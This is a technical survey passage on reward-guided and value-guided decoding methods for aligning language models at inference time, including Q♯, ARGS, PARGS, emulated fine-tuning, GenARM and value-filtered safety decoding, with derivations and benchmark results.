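Zhou and colleagues tested Q♯ on GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, and on 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for an incorrect one, so the tests used no reward model or human preferences. A 1-billion-parameter guide steered 8-billion-parameter base models at η = 0.1. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with one sample per problem, and the KL divergence in nats.

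| Test and base model | Unguided | Plain values | Soft values | KL, plain | KL, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 69.1 | 77.8 | 78.4 | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 25.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 8B | 43.9 | 45.3 | 46.7 | 26.8 | 8.69 |

The accuracy gains over plain values are small. On MATH, the 1.4-point gain is about seven problems. The difference in divergence is much larger. In every row, decoding with soft values produces less than half the divergence of decoding with plain values. Zhou and colleagues also varied the guidance strength on GSM8K validation problems. Soft values gave higher accuracy at the same divergence, and strong guidance with plain values pushed accuracy below that of the unguided model.

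But these experiments don't reproduce the failure in the tree. When every reward is 0 or 1, the plain value is the chance of success, and the soft value always rises with it. Both guides therefore rank the candidate tokens in the same order and differ only in how strongly they favour the better ones. Suppose two tokens lead to correct answers 90% and 45% of the time. At η = 0.1, plain values multiply the odds of the first over the second by e^4.5, or about 90. Soft values multiply them by 2, almost exactly as FUDGE's rule would. This gentler reweighting is a likely reason for the lower divergence. These experiments don't settle whether soft values choose better tokens under a preference reward, which can take many values.

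The small guide also helped much larger models. On MATH, the 1-billion-parameter guide raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B from 60.6% to 63.1%, and a 3-billion-parameter guide raised it to 64.1%. With a majority vote over eight answers, the two guides raised accuracy from 69.0% to 72.5% and 72.7%, respectively. For Llama 3 70B, they raised single-answer accuracy only from 45.6% to 46.4% and 46.7%, and majority-vote accuracy fell from 55.6% to 55.5% and 55.3%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that guidance made the answers more varied, which helps on hard problems but splits the vote on easier ones. The drop is less than two problems out of 500, so it may be too small to need explaining.

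The same network can also score complete solutions. When it was used to pick the best of eight unguided answers from Llama 3 8B, accuracy on GSM8K reached 85.9%, compared with 78.4% for a single guided answer. Picking from eight guided answers gave 86.0%. Guidance therefore added almost nothing to selection in that test, although selection requires generating eight full responses. A vote weighted by the network's scores was more accurate, reaching 88.5% with unguided answers and 89.2% with guided ones.

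Another experiment used star-shaped graphs, in which several paths lead away from a centre. The model must write the path to a given end. A GPT-2 model trained on such graphs learns to pick the first step at random and follow that path, so with five paths it succeeds about a fifth of the time. Both soft and plain values corrected the first step. *PITA* (Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) reports 97.0% accuracy for soft values and 98.6% for plain values on graphs with five paths. The reward was again 0 or 1, so both guides should prefer the same first step. Three fine-tuning methods stayed close to chance or fell below it. Zhou and colleagues suspect that a model that has learned the shortcut has trouble unlearning it.

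Bobbili and colleagues also replaced the correctness check on GSM8K with a reward model trained on preference pairs. Q♯ then solved 67.2% of the problems, compared with 69.1% for the unguided Llama 3 8B, and majority-vote accuracy fell from 85.8% to 78.1%. They ran this version as a baseline for their own method and found it sensitive to how the reward model was trained. Even so, the result shows that using the right formula for value doesn't make up for a poor reward.

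### Learning from guided responses

*Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a related method, iterative value refinement, with preference rewards. This method also collects new data with the current guide, but it leaves guidance on until the response ends. The first round uses CD-FUDGE's regression with four responses per prompt. In the second round, the guided model writes the responses, and their rewards become the training targets. The guide's predictions therefore move from the reward expected without guidance towards the reward expected with it.

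In the two-branch tree, this change can correct the first choice. Liu and colleagues collect their second round of responses at λ = 2. At that setting, a guide with accurate values would raise the chance of the good ending on the right from 5% to 28%. A guide trained on those responses would then give the right branch a value of 0.28, which is higher than the left branch's value.

Their target still differs from the soft value because it includes the expected reward but not the divergence needed to obtain it. Suppose the left branch gave a reward of 0.8 instead of 0.1. At η = 0.1, a guided model would get a reward of nearly 1 on the right, so this target would favour the right branch. But the right branch's soft value is only 0.70. Going right would add 0.2 to the reward but incur a divergence penalty of about 0.3.

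Liu and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts and on conversations from the Anthropic HH dataset, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness. At a KL divergence of 0.8 nats, the method's summaries had a reward of about 3.5, while summaries from three other guided methods scored below 3.2. In the conversations, GPT-4 preferred the guided responses to the base model's in 77.5% of comparisons. The same rate was 68.5% for the method of Han and colleagues, 64.9% for CD-FUDGE and 72.5% for a model fine-tuned with DPO on freshly sampled responses.

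GPT-4 was not used to train the guide, so its judgments provide some check on whether the guide merely exploits the reward model. But each test used only 300 prompts, and a preference over the base model doesn't show how two guided methods would compare.

An ablation separates the effect of the second round from that of the extra samples. In both versions, the guide chose among short blocks of text:

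| Average reward | Summaries | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| CD-FUDGE | 4.05 | about 2.7 |
| Han and colleagues' method | 4.15 | about 2.7 |
| Four responses per prompt, one round | 4.25 | 2.8 |
| Four responses per prompt, two rounds | 4.30 | 3.1 |

Most of the improvement came from sampling more responses per prompt for summaries and from the second round for conversations, where a third round added only a little more. Liu and colleagues estimate that the full method needs eight times as much training computation as the two simpler guides. The conversation result is the better evidence that values should reflect later guidance, but it is indirect because the second round also trained the guide on better prefixes, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

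### Borrowing continuations from an aligned model

A fine-tuned model can approximate the steered model whose future rewards the guide must estimate. *Transfer Q\** (Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) starts from a model already aligned with DPO. At each step, the method takes ten likely next tokens and has the aligned model complete the response once after each. A reward model scores the ten completions, and the method uses the scores as values for exponential reweighting. This avoids training a value network, but a 200-token response could require 2,000 completions, and each value comes from a single rollout.

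Transfer Q\* also takes its starting probabilities from the aligned model, so it steers a model that developers have already fine-tuned. Its results therefore show what guidance can add to fine-tuning, but not that guidance can replace it.

The method's theoretical limit on divergence from the original, untuned model offers little protection in practice because it contains a term that grows with the number of tokens. If rewards range from 0 to 1, at the strength used in the experiments, that term alone allows a divergence of up to 200 nats for a 200-token response, while Mudgal and colleagues stopped their comparisons at 10 nats.

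Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to rate pairs of responses to 300 prompts in each of three set-ups. Transfer Q\* won or tied against the DPO model alone in 70% to 77% of cases. Against ARGS, which applies a reward model directly to partial text, it won or tied in 68% to 74% of cases when both methods steered the same DPO model. The ARGS result suggests that it helps to complete the text before scoring it.

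The win-or-tie rate against Controlled Decoding was 65% to 67%, but the comparison is weak. The original code was unavailable, so Chakraborty and colleagues used an approximation without a trained value network. Counting ties as successes also makes the method look better. At a 67% win-or-tie rate, the method lost a third of the comparisons and could have won even fewer outright.

If the available model was aligned to a different reward, Chakraborty and colleagues correct for the difference with importance weights. A completion counts more if a model aligned to the desired reward would be more likely than the available model to write it, and less if it would be less likely. In their tests, including one where the two rewards differed greatly, the corrected version earned a higher average reward than the other decoding methods.

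### Reusing the value network from PPO

Developers usually discard PPO's value network when training ends. The network learns to predict the reward that the tuned model will earn from a prefix, minus the penalties for diverging from the starting model in the rest of the text. If PPO found the ideal solution and later rewards weren't discounted, this prediction would equal the soft value. Real training doesn't reach that solution, but the network was still trained on partial text and alongside the model it will steer.

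Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, kept the network and used it to guide the tuned model through Monte Carlo tree search, the planning method behind the Go program AlphaGo. Before choosing each token, their method, PPO-MCTS, explores possible continuations in up to 50 simulations:

1. Starting from the current prefix, the search repeatedly picks the token with the highest sum of estimated value and an exploration bonus. The bonus is larger for tokens that the language model finds likely and the search has rarely tried.
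2. On reaching an unexplored prefix, it adds that prefix's most probable next tokens to the tree.
3. The value network scores the new prefix. If the response is complete, the search uses the actual reward instead.
4. The search updates the value estimates of all the prefixes on the path.

The search then chooses a token based on how often the simulations visited each one. It can therefore reject a token because of what comes several steps later, even if the value network's first estimate was too high.

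PPO-MCTS starts each untried token at the value of its parent prefix. Standard tree search starts untried tokens at zero, which caused trouble in early experiments because PPO's values can be in the tens. The search would keep choosing a token with a value of 20, for example, over every untried alternative, and so behave like greedy decoding.

The largest gains came in a task where the model had to continue a text with the opposite sentiment. Search raised the success rate from 52% to 87% when the goal was positive text and from 65% to 91% when it was negative. Human judges also more often rated the search output closer to the desired sentiment than the output of the tuned model alone. But they more often judged the tuned model's output to be on topic, by 44% to 37% for positive text and 50% to 30% for negative.

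Picking the best of 50 complete responses barely changed the success rate, but this test used the value network to rank them, whereas ordinary best-of-N uses the reward model. PPO-MCTS also used actual rewards whenever its search reached the end of a response. The comparison therefore doesn't show that search beats best-of-N in general.

Gains were smaller on tasks closer to everyday chatbot use. On helpful and harmless dialogue, search raised the average reward from 1.72 to 1.75, and human judges preferred its responses by a margin of 5 percentage points. Replacing the value network with the reward model lowered the reward to 1.70, slightly below the tuned model alone. When the model generated background facts to help another model answer questions, the average accuracy of the answers rose from 58.7% to 59.1%. Liu and colleagues roughly estimate that a search with 50 simulations per token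 takes about 100 times as long as ordinary sampling, although reusing parts of the tree reduces this.

They also tried the value network without search. They sampled each token from the most likely candidates using only the candidates' values, and the average dialogue reward fell to 0.89, about half of what the tuned model got on its own. Exponential reweighting also uses the language model's probabilities, so this failure isn't direct evidence against it.

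## Scoring unfinished text from preference data and from pairs of models

Learning plain or soft values requires sampling rollouts, scoring them and fitting a network to the results. Other methods get token scores from what developers often already have: a reward model, the preference pairs used to train it, or the same language model before and after tuning. These scores are used in decoding much as values are, but it is less clear what they estimate.

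### Running a reward model on a prefix

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, use no value model at all. At each step, they take the base model's ten most likely tokens, append each one to the prefix s, and run an ordinary reward model on the result. The score of a token z is

ln p(z) + w × r(s + z)

where w is the guidance strength. The greedy version picks the token with the highest score, and another version samples from the softmax of the scores. This is exponential reweighting with the reward of an unfinished text in place of its value.

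The main test of ARGS used LLaMA 7B on the Anthropic HH conversations. ARGS raised the average reward by 19.6% over greedy decoding, but the percentage means little because the zero point of a preference reward is arbitrary. GPT-4 compared responses to 300 prompts and rated those from ARGS at least as good as those from greedy decoding in 64% of cases. Greedy decoding is a weak baseline. In one example, it produced the same question, about how many strings of lights to connect, three times. Against top-k sampling, the rate was only 54%, and since this includes ties, ARGS may not have won more often than it lost.

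On a smaller model, ARGS earned a slightly higher reward (5.98) than PPO (5.88) or DPO (5.65). ARGS chose its tokens using the same reward model that graded the responses. This gave it an advantage over DPO, which never used that model. *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) later compared ARGS with DPO on LLaMA 7B, with GPT-4 as the judge, and DPO won 71% of the comparisons. It also reported that ARGS produced gibberish as responses got longer.

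Increasing w raised the reward up to a point, then lowered it. If r(s + z) estimated the final reward well, one would expect the text to lose coherence at high w but the reward to fall less. Khanov and colleagues suspect that strong guidance favours tokens that score well immediately at the expense of the whole response.

### Why prefix scores can be arbitrary

A reward model's training loss includes only its scores for finished responses. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that the model can therefore fit the preference data and still give prefixes arbitrary scores.

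Their example is a reward model that gives every prefix a score of zero and assigns the whole reward at the last token. It is a valid reward model because it ranks finished responses correctly. Used as a guide, however, it would multiply every candidate's probability by the same factor, leaving the base model's distribution unchanged until the last token.

The theorem is about what training permits. In practice, a network probably scores a fragment much as it would a short finished response, and that score is often informative. Rashid and colleagues tested this on 40 pairs of human-written summaries, leaving a quarter of the pairs whole and cutting the rest to 25%, 50% or 75% of their length. Two people picked the more promising summary in each pair. The reward model agreed with them on 80% of the whole summaries but on only 43% to 50% of the cut ones, which is no better than chance. But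 there were only about ten pairs at each length, so the difference between 80% and 50% is about three pairs.

### Prefixes that inherit a label

Rashid and colleagues' remedy, PARGS, trains the reward model on prefixes too. For each preference pair, it cuts both responses to the same number of tokens and labels the preferred response's prefix as the better one. It then applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the two prefix scores as if they were scores for finished responses.

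Many of these labels look wrong individually. If both responses begin "That's a great question", one opening is labeled better than an identical one, and if a winning response starts badly and recovers, its bad opening is still labeled a winner. As with CD-FUDGE, the training relies on averaging over many responses. Rashid and colleagues argue that with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the gap between two prefix scores gives the probability that a response with one beginning beats a response with the other, so a gap of one point would again mean a 73% probability.

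The score therefore depends on how a prefix tends to continue in the preference dataset, not on how the base model would continue it. If the dataset's writers usually followed "Your opening is dull" with a good suggestion, that prefix will score well even if the base model tends to stop there.

The argument also assumes that one number per prefix can reproduce all these probabilities, which isn't always possible. Suppose prefix A always leads to a reward of 0, prefix C always leads to 5, and prefix B leads to 10 or −10 with equal chance. B beats A half the time, so the two need equal scores. C beats A more than 99% of the time, so those scores would predict that it beats B as often, but C beats B only about half the time. The network can only approximate these probabilities, and the approximation will be worst for prefixes with uncertain outcomes.

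PARGS uses the scores for exponential reweighting, and Rashid and colleagues work out how the result relates to RLHF. Imagine a model trained with RLHF to write only the first i tokens of a response, with the prefix score as its reward. Its ideal distribution gives each prefix a probability proportional to

p(prefix) × e^(λr(prefix))

Now imagine another model trained to write only the first i − 1 tokens. Dividing the longer prefix's probability under one model by the shorter prefix's probability under the other gives, up to a constant,

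p(z) × e^(λ(r(s + z) − r(s)))

Renormalising cancels the shared r(s) and leaves the PARGS distribution for the next token. PARGS therefore samples from a ratio of two RLHF policies, and the pair changes at every position.

A single fine-tuned model is more consistent, because its probability for a prefix is the sum of its probabilities for all the responses that begin with that prefix. If r were the exact soft value, the two policies would agree in this sense and the ratio would reproduce the ideal RLHF model. Training r on inherited labels does not guarantee this. Rashid and colleagues accept this limitation to avoid summing over every possible continuation.

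### How well PARGS works

Rashid and colleagues tested PARGS on Reddit summaries with GPT-2 large, on Anthropic HH dialogue with Llama 2 7B, and on the general instructions in the UltraFeedback dataset with Zephyr 7B. A separate reward model, trained on full responses, graded 100 responses per method:

| Average reward | Summaries | Dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, top-k sampling | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
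| Controlled Decoding (CD-FUDGE) | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |
| DPO | 0.81 | −0.79 | −0.57 |
| PPO | 2.41 | not tested | not tested |

PARGS has its strongest results on summarization. Its reward was significantly higher than that of every other method except PPO, and GPT-4 preferred its summaries to those of all five comparison methods, including ARGS (73%), DPO (59%) and PPO (56%).

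PARGS did much less well on dialogue. Its improvement in reward was statistically significant only against top-k sampling. GPT-4 preferred PARGS to ARGS by 49% to 40%, with the rest ties, but preferred DPO to PARGS by 59% to 27% and best-of-10 to PARGS by 53% to 36%. On UltraFeedback, PARGS lost to best-of-10 by 52% to 29% and beat DPO by 65% to 28%. The win over DPO is weak evidence for PARGS, because the DPO model received less reward than the model it started from, which suggests that its training went wrong.

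People also compared UltraFeedback responses, making 20 judgements for each opponent. PARGS won 9, tied 10 and lost 1 against ARGS, and won 12, tied 5 and lost 3 against DPO. In English-to-German translation, where the preferred versions were human corrections, greedy PARGS raised the BLEU score (a measure of overlap with reference translations) from 31.7 to 33.2, while ARGS lowered it to 29.4. Both changes are smaller than the reported errors of about 3.5 points.

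Training on prefixes works well only with enough of them. With as many prefixes as full responses, the average reward on summaries was 1.64, barely above ARGS. It rose to 2.32 with 1.5 times as many prefixes as full responses, and adding more made little difference. Training on prefixes didn't remove the problem that Khanov and colleagues had seen with strong guidance. In a separate sensitivity test with ten candidates per step, the reward fell from 3.88 to 2.65 when the guidance strength rose from 2.0 to 2.5.

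### The ratio of two models

Another source of token scores is a language model that someone has already tuned. The ideal RLHF model gives a response its untuned probability times e^(r/η), divided by a constant for the prompt. Let t be the tuned model's probabilities and u the untuned model's. Solving for the reward gives

r(response) = η ln( t(response) / u(response) ) + constant

DPO is based on this rearrangement. The rearrangement also splits the reward into token scores, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Each token contributes η ln( t(z) / u(z) ), which is positive if tuning made the token more likely and negative if it made the token less likely.

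The ideal tuned model also follows the soft-value rule for each token, t(z) = u(z) e^((V\*(s + z) − V\*(s))/η). Taking logarithms gives

η ln( t(z) / u(z) ) = V\*(s + z) − V\*(s)

If the tuning was ideal, the log-ratio equals the amount by which a token raises the soft value. V\*(s) is the same for every candidate, so the log-ratio ranks the candidates in the same order as the soft value. This score is called an implicit value because no network was trained to output it.

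To steer a base model with probabilities p, the guide puts the log-ratio into exponential reweighting. The exponential undoes the logarithm, and the result is

q(z) ∝ p(z) × ( t(z) / u(z) )^α

where α is the guidance strength. Suppose tuning a small model moved "slow" from 0.5 to 0.8 and "dull" from 0.5 to 0.2. The ratios are 1.6 and 0.4. If a larger base model gives the two words probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, guidance at α = 1 changes them to 0.63 and 0.37, and at α = 2 to 0.87 and 0.13. If the base model is the untuned small model itself, α = 1 simply reproduces the tuned one.

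### Emulated fine-tuning

*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) applies this formula at α = 1 to a large untuned model, using the ratio from a pair of small models, and calls the method emulated fine-tuning. One of its examples is a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model gives high probability to places but doesn't pick out the right one. The large untuned model gives high probability to the right place, but also to his year of birth. The ratio from the small pair favours places over years, so combining it with the large model's probabilities favours the right place.

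The exact target is the large model's probability for a whole response times the small pair's ratio for that response, normalised over all possible responses. Summing over all responses is intractable, so Mitchell and colleagues normalise at each token. The two procedures agree when the large model and the small pair's untuned model are the same, but generally not otherwise.

The tests covered three model families, using everyday requests and questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. On average, emulated fine-tuning closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small tuned model and the large tuned one. Helpfulness improved less and depended more on the size of the tuned pair. These results fit the idea that a model learns facts mostly before tuning and how to respond mostly during it.

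GPT-4 graded the answers for factual errors, a difficult task for both models and people. On 100 answers, GPT-4 and human annotators agreed only 61% of the time about whether an answer contained an error. The researchers examined 30 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them.

Ratios of small probabilities are a potential weakness. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in ten thousand, the ratio is 100, though neither estimate may be reliable. Mitchell and colleagues tried leaving unlikely tokens at the small tuned model's probabilities, with no adjustment from the large model. The mildest version reduced factual errors from 0.300 to 0.289 per answer, but two stricter versions increased them to about 0.35. Noisy ratios therefore don't seem to have been the main source of errors in that experiment.

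### Searching with the ratio

The log-ratio can also rank longer pieces of text. Adding up the token scores from the start of a response gives

η ln( t(prefix) / u(prefix) ) = V\*(prefix) − V\*(prompt)

again if the tuning was ideal. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, a different group from the one behind Q♯, use this sum for block-wise guidance. Their method keeps several partial responses, samples a few continuations of each from the base model, and retains those with the highest summed log-ratio. The base model's next-token probabilities stay as they are, so the models don't need a shared vocabulary.

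In controlled tests, small GPT-2 models steered larger ones, and a "gold" reward model scored the outputs in place of human judges. For positive film reviews, emulated fine-tuning with a tuned strength did best where the models' vocabularies allowed its use. For summaries, search did much better than emulated fine-tuning. *Weak-to-Strong Search* suggests that changing single words ("hate" to "love") is enough to make a review positive, whereas a good summary depends on longer stretches of text.

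The results with different search settings also indicate how reliable the sum is partway through a response. If it is accurate, following only the best partial response should be fairly safe. With GPT-2 XL and 16 continuations per round, following only the best partial review gave a reward of 4.61, while keeping eight gave 4.36. For summaries, the rewards were −0.20 and 1.01, respectively. The early ranking of summaries was evidently often wrong, so keeping alternatives helped.

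The method was also tested on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with its own. The score is a win rate corrected for length, because judges tend to favour long answers. Guidance from Zephyr 7B and its untuned version raised the rate from 10.1% to 13.7% for Llama 2 7B, from 34.4% to 37.9% for Llama 3 70B, and from 16.0% to 20.1% for GPT-3.5. Zephyr itself won only about 10% of the time, so the difference that tuning made to a weak model also helped models that were already much better.

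### Reward models that score every token

Xu and colleagues leave out the untuned model. Their guide, called an autoregressive reward model, is an ordinary language model with next-token probabilities g(z), and the reward of a response is defined as the sum of its token log-probabilities:

r(response) = Σ ln g(z)

Training uses whole preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss, so prefixes don't need their own labels. Decoding multiplies the base model's probability p(z) by the guide's score g(z) raised to the power α. A guide trained on harmlessness data gave high scores to "respect" and "kind" and low scores to "ignore" and "cruel".

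This design answers part of Rashid and colleagues' objection. The guide's next-token probabilities must add up to one, so the probability of a prefix equals the total probability of all responses that begin with it. The scores of finished responses therefore determine those of prefixes. Xu and colleagues also prove that any reward function can be turned into a log-probability by subtracting a constant for each prompt, which changes neither the predicted preferences nor the ideal RLHF model.

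But the proof concerns whole responses, and GenARM, like emulated fine-tuning, normalises at each token. The guide's probability for a prefix sums over every possible ending, weighting each by its reward alone, whereas the soft value also weights each ending by its probability under the base model. For any desired distribution, setting g to the renormalised ratio of the desired probabilities to the base model's would produce that distribution exactly at α = 1. Preference training doesn't optimise for that g, because its loss doesn't include the base model's probabilities.

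Leaving out the untuned model can also sharpen the base model's distribution. If tuning changed nothing, the ratio t/u would be 1 everywhere and guidance would have no effect. But an autoregressive guide used without that ratio would still be a copy of the language model it started from. If that is also the base model, guidance at α = 1 squares every probability before renormalising, which is the same as halving the temperature. Some of GenARM's improvement over a base model could therefore come from making likely tokens even more likely.

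On the HH conversations, GPT-4 preferred GenARM to ARGS by 65% to 26%, to a shortened version of Transfer Q\* by 66% to 28%, and to DPO only narrowly, by 48% to 45%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where responses were compared with those of the 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model, a guide of the same size did better than DPO when steering that model and nearly as well as DPO when steering the 13-billion version. With the 70-billion version, it recovered just over 70% of the improvement from DPO. It also beat best-of-16 at all three sizes. These results are much better than those ARGS achieved from the same kind of data, and they suggest that a reward model must be built to score tokens if it is to guide decoding token by token.

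Later methods keep the same token score. *PARM* (2025) and *UniARM* (2026) adapt it to several preferences at once. In *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use it to reduce invented details in image descriptions. To make preference pairs without human annotators, they have a model describe several altered copies of an image and merge the descriptions. They treat the merged text as better than the model's description of the original image. They describe the guide's signal as a log-ratio, but their decoding formula, like GenARM's, multiplies by the guide's probability alone.

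### Implicit values for tokens, explicit values for chunks

*Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares implicit values with explicit values, which come from a trained value model. It tests each kind both for adjusting single tokens and for choosing among chunks of 30 tokens. The combined method, Integrated Value Guidance, uses implicit values for tokens and explicit values for chunks.

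The table gives their 2024 length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. The implicit values came from Tulu 2 7B before and after DPO.

| Base model | Unguided | Implicit, tokens | Implicit, chunks | Explicit, chunks | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 10.0 | 10.1 | 12.0 | 13.8 | 16.5 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 16.9 | 16.1 | 18.6 | 19.3 | 20.7 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 19.5 | 19.6 | 22.8 | 27.5 | 26.5 |
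| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 25.6 | 25.3 | 28.6 | 32.5 | 33.8 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that implicit values suit tokens and explicit values suit chunks, which is true as a comparison between the two kinds. When explicit values adjusted single tokens, an independent reward model's average score for Mistral's responses fell from 2.05 to −8.01, while implicit values raised it slightly, to 2.27. But implicit values worked better on chunks than on tokens for all four base models, and on single tokens they hardly changed the win rate.

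The comparison in the table isn't quite fair to implicit values, because the explicit values came from one of the best reward models available at the time. Liu and colleagues also ran a version in which both kinds came from Llama 2 7B and the same preference data. Explicit values still did better on chunks for every base model, by 1 to 4 points. Across the two versions, combining both kinds beat using only explicit values on chunks in five of eight cases. The combination lost both times on Mistral, one of the models Liu and colleagues cite in their abstract to promote it.

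Liu and colleagues do not explain the pattern. One plausible reason is that a tuned language model learns a probability for every token in every context, whereas a trained value network may score rare tokens badly, as Han and colleagues found with one common design. Such errors do more harm when the guide chooses among tokens than when it scores a fluent chunk the base model has already written. The collapse is also weak evidence about value models in general, since Han and colleagues and the Q♯ group both used theirs successfully to guide decoding token by token.

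### When a log-ratio is a value

If tuning reaches the RLHF optimum, the summed log-ratio differs from the soft value only by a scale factor and a constant that depends only on the prompt. It can therefore rank two partial responses to the same prompt, which is all that decoding requires. Because it doesn't predict the reward, a developer can't check it against rollouts as directly as Han and colleagues checked their value model.

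Real tuning doesn't reach the optimum for the intended reward, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that any tuned model is optimal for the reward defined by its own log-ratio. *From r to Q* (2024) proves a related result that applies when each token leads to exactly one new text. In that case, every assignment of rewards to tokens corresponds to exactly one set of optimal Q-values. A log-ratio is therefore always a value under some reward, but whether it reflects people's preferences depends on what the tuned model learned.

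An implicit reward model may not learn preferences in a general form. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) derives how training on one preference pair changes the implicit reward of other responses. Part of the change depends on whether those responses share tokens with the pair. A response that makes the same good point as the preferred one in different words may therefore gain little.

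The soft value also assumes that the untuned model in the pair writes the rest of the text. In the two-branch tree at η = 1, a small model that makes the good second choice 5% of the time should go left, because the right branch has a soft value of only 0.08. For a large model that makes that choice 60% of the time, the right branch has a soft value of 0.71, but the small pair's log-ratio would still push the large model left. *Weak-to-Strong Search* acknowledges that the steered model may not be able to achieve the value that the log-ratio represents, though in this example it could achieve far more.

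Guidance strength causes a similar problem, because a tuned model is trained at a single η. Raising the ratio to a higher power scales the existing scores without recalculating them. If the small model was tuned at η = 1, setting α = 10 raises the odds of going left by about a fifth, whereas soft values calculated for η = 0.1 would multiply the odds of going right by about 400.

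## Whether to steer every token or only some

Exponential reweighting shifts probability wherever the candidates' values differ, so it changes the base model's distribution at least slightly at almost every step. Several papers from 2026 argue that a guide should leave that distribution unchanged at most steps, because the guide's scores are noisy and each change can damage qualities that the reward doesn't measure, such as fluency or style.

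### Barring only the bad tokens

In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues apply this idea to safety. The reward is 1 if the finished response is safe and 0 if it isn't, so a prefix's value is the probability that the base model would finish it safely. Their method, value-filtered decoding, bars every token whose value is below a threshold c and keeps the relative probabilities of the others. If Z is the total base probability of the tokens that pass, the steered distribution is

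q(z) = p(z) / Z if V(s + z) ≥ c, and 0 otherwise

Of all the distributions that give the barred tokens no probability, this one diverges least from the base model. The divergence is ln(1/Z).

The earlier three-token example had base probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for A, B and C, and values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. With c = 0.4, the filter removes A and raises the probability of B to 0.75 and C to 0.25. B stays three times as likely as C, although C has a much higher value. The expected value rises from 0.36 to 0.60, with a divergence of 0.92 nats. Exponential reweighting can reach the same expected value with a divergence of 0.44 nats, at a λ of about 3.4.

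Filtering is therefore an inefficient way to change a single token, but it has the advantage of leaving most tokens unchanged. If the three values had been 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the filter would have done nothing, while reweighting at the same λ would have cut A's probability from 0.60 to 0.49.

With exact values, the filter would produce only safe responses, provided that the prompt has a value of at least c. A prefix's value is the average of the values one token later, so at least one next token has a value at least as high as the prefix's, and the filter can always allow that token. A complete unsafe response has a value of 0, so the filter would block its last token if it hadn't already blocked an earlier one. The threshold then only determines how close to unsafe a partial response can get. A learned guide is much less reliable than this.

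The method draws one token from the base model and accepts it if its value is high enough. Otherwise it draws 39 more and takes the first that passes, or the one with the highest value if none does.

### How often the filter disturbs a safe response

Some responses look risky halfway through and still end safely. A filter that acts at the risky point changes a response that needed no help. Einbinder and colleagues prove a limit on how often this happens. Let V₀ be the value of the prompt, which is the base model's chance of answering it safely. Among the safe responses that the base model would write, the share whose value ever drops below c is at most

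c / (1 − c) × (1 − V₀) / V₀

With a 0.9 chance of a safe response and c = 0.3, the bound is 0.43 × 0.11, so the filter affects at most about 4.8% of safe responses.

The proof uses the fact that the value is a martingale under the base model, meaning that its average after one more token equals its current level. Among responses that end safely, the value tends to rise, because tokens that lead to safe endings are overrepresented. But the odds of an unsafe ending, (1 − V)/V, stay level on average. By Bayes' rule, a safe response continues with token z with probability p(z) V(s + z) / V(s). Averaging the new odds with these weights gives

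Σ p(z) V(s + z) / V(s) × (1 − V(s + z)) / V(s + z) = Σ p(z) (1 − V(s + z)) / V(s) = (1 − V(s)) / V(s)

In the worked case, the odds start at 1/9, and a value of 0.3 corresponds to odds of 7/3, which is 21 times higher. A gambler who plays a fair game and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 21 chance of turning one coin into 21, because otherwise stopping at 21 coins would be profitable on average. Ville's inequality gives the same bound, about 4.8%, for a 21-fold rise in any non-negative quantity that stays level on average.

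The limit is much looser for prompts that the base model handles badly. It is 43% at V₀ = 0.5 with the same threshold. For a set of prompts, the overall share of safe responses replaces V₀ in the formula, so the limit is about 7% for a base model that is safe 86% of the time.

A learned value breaks the guarantee because its prediction at one token may not equal the average of its predictions one token later. A single low prediction triggers the filter, so one large error among several hundred tokens can disturb a safe response. In these experiments, the guide separated safe from unsafe responses well, but its predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 0.13 to 0.20 on average.

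Einbinder and colleagues restore the guarantee by calibrating the threshold. They collect safe responses that the base model wrote to new prompts and record the lowest predicted value in each. They then set c as high as possible while keeping the share of these lowest values that fall below it to a chosen level α, with a small correction for sample size. If later prompts come from the same source, the filter will disturb at most α of the safe responses on average, however inaccurate the guide is. However, a poor guide gives low scores to many safe responses, which forces c down and lets more unsafe responses through. Because the guarantee is an average over prompts, the filter could still disturb some kinds of harmless request much more often than α.

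### How filtering compares with reweighting

Results vary greatly with α. The table shows percentages for the Anthropic HH prompts, on which 84% of the base model's responses were safe.

| α | Responses left unchanged | Judged safe | Judged helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83 | 83 | 50 |
| 0.25 | 64 | 90 | 48 |
| 0.45 | 44 | 94 | 45 |
| 0.65 | 31 | 96 | 43 |
| 0.85 | 13 | 96 | 42 |

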